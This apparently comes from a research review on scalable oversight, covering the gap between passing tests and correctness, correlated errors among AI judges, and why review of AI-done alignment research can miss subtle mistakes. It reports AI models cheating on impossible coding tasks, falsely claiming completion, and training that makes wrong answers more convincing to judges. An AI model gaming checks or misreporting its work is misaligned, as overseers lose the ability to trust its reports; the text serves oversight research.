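Software tests usually leave a larger gap, because a program can pass every supplied test and still fail on other inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. This assumes that the tests played no part in producing the program. Training a model against a fixed set of tests selects for programs that pass those tests, including programs that fail on other inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests in their dataset.

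To measure the gap, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest training a system on some requirements and testing it on others. They score each violation between 0 and 1, according to the square of how far the system misses the requirement's threshold. The number of new requirements that is enough to estimate how much worse the system does on the whole population of requirements than on the training ones is

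N = 8 × log(4/δ) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error in the estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The method also uses 1/ε examples of each requirement and an equal number of draws from the training requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,500 new requirements with 10 examples each.

The guarantee covers only the population of requirements that the developer samples from. If everyone who writes requirements overlooks the same danger, the new requirements will omit it too. Human bias then affects the list of requirements instead of the verdicts on individual answers.

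### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Developers might hope to cancel out the biases of AI assistants by using many of them, but shared errors limit the gain, as with Kohli's nine AI judges, which were worth about two independent votes. Suppose each assistant's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two assistants have correlation ρ. The average of k assistants then has an error with variance

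σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as the developer adds assistants, but the first, ρσ², remains. The table shows the result when each assistant is typically off by 10 points.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error, 10 assistants | Typical error, 1,000 assistants | Independent assistants that 10 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 0.3 points | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 7.1 points | 1.8 |
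| 0.9 | 9.5 points | 9.5 points | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 1 |

Averaging ten assistants with nearly the same blind spot is therefore about as good as using one. The formula also assumes that errors average to zero across questions. If every assistant scores confident answers 5 points too high, their average will too, however correlated their errors are.

Real models do make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time even with each model right only 70% of the time.

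Older results suggest that this is not specific to law. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong on a general test of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, although mistakes in the answer key could explain some such cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If that pattern continues, better assistants will make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching one another's.

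Adding a person to a group of AI judges may help more than adding another model. Xu and colleagues found that in one set of conversations, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Their overall gain was small, which shows that it is hard to know when to rely on the person and when to rely on the AI.

### Mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply these concerns to a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next AI system is safe. They argue that the research could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Much of the research depends on questions that have no clear test and that people judge poorly, such as how much a laboratory experiment reveals about a deployed system.

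Their central argument is that training selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 100 and miss 100. If training then eliminates each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next set has 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones. The same reviewers now catch 18 and miss 82. They see 82% fewer mistakes, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%, and their catch rate has dropped from 50% to 18%.

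Bowkis and colleagues expect other problems to make AI mistakes harder to catch than human ones. The mistakes may be ones that people don't make and wouldn't think to look for. There may be too much work for reviewers to check carefully, and some arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow.

A collection of papers can also mislead even when each one is sound. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start even, and each of ten papers doubles them. If the papers provide independent evidence, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. If they all provide the same evidence because they depend on one shared assumption, the odds are only 2 to 1, and that chance is about 33%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine uncertain findings that are related in this way.

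This argument is mostly about future research, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples, but they add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to human judges, are more directly relevant. OpenAI's code reviewer has so far shown no clear loss of effectiveness, although that is hard to measure for the reasons given earlier.

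Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can judge but other people can't, with the experts' verdicts as the answer key. Researchers could also use finished projects that an AI has not seen in training, or have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. Each test would measure whether a method helps people find mistakes they normally miss.

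Another proposal is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people can check properly. Researchers would score the studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the original conclusions. This would give reviewers less to read, but studies would also score well if they reproduced a mistake shared by all the original papers.

### Comparison of the methods

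| Method | Part of the bias it targets | Evidence that it does so | New bias it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mistakes that an opponent can expose | People corrected more false beliefs than they acquired in one study; results with AI judges vary | Persuasive tricks, such as extra length |
| AI-written critiques | Flaws that judges overlook | People found 45% of planted flaws instead of 27% (Saunders and colleagues); no significant help on hard competition code (McAleese and colleagues) | Invented flaws and the critic's own blind spots |
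| AI search results and quotations | Missing facts | Raters gained 8 points where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong, until they had more practice (Jain and colleagues) | One-sided choice of evidence |
| AI verdicts or suggested answers | Mistakes on questions that the AI gets right | A gain of 17.4 points where the AI was right, but no clear gain where it was wrong (Xu and colleagues) | Over-reliance |
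| Splitting a task, including recursive reward modelling | Mistakes caused by long or complex work | Gains on three kinds of question, none on deception and a loss on science, all without recursion (Xu and colleagues) | A poor choice of parts; shared errors that add up |
| AI feedback based on principles | Fatigue and inconsistency | Little direct evidence; models agreed on 67% of critiques (Ball) | Biases of the model and of the principles' authors |
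| Tests and proof checkers | All human bias in the verdicts they replace | True by construction for a sound proof checker and a correctly stated theorem (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | Rewards for passing the check without meeting the aim |
| Panels of AI judges | Mistakes peculiar to one model | A 15-model vote was less accurate than the best single model (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | False confidence when the judges agree |
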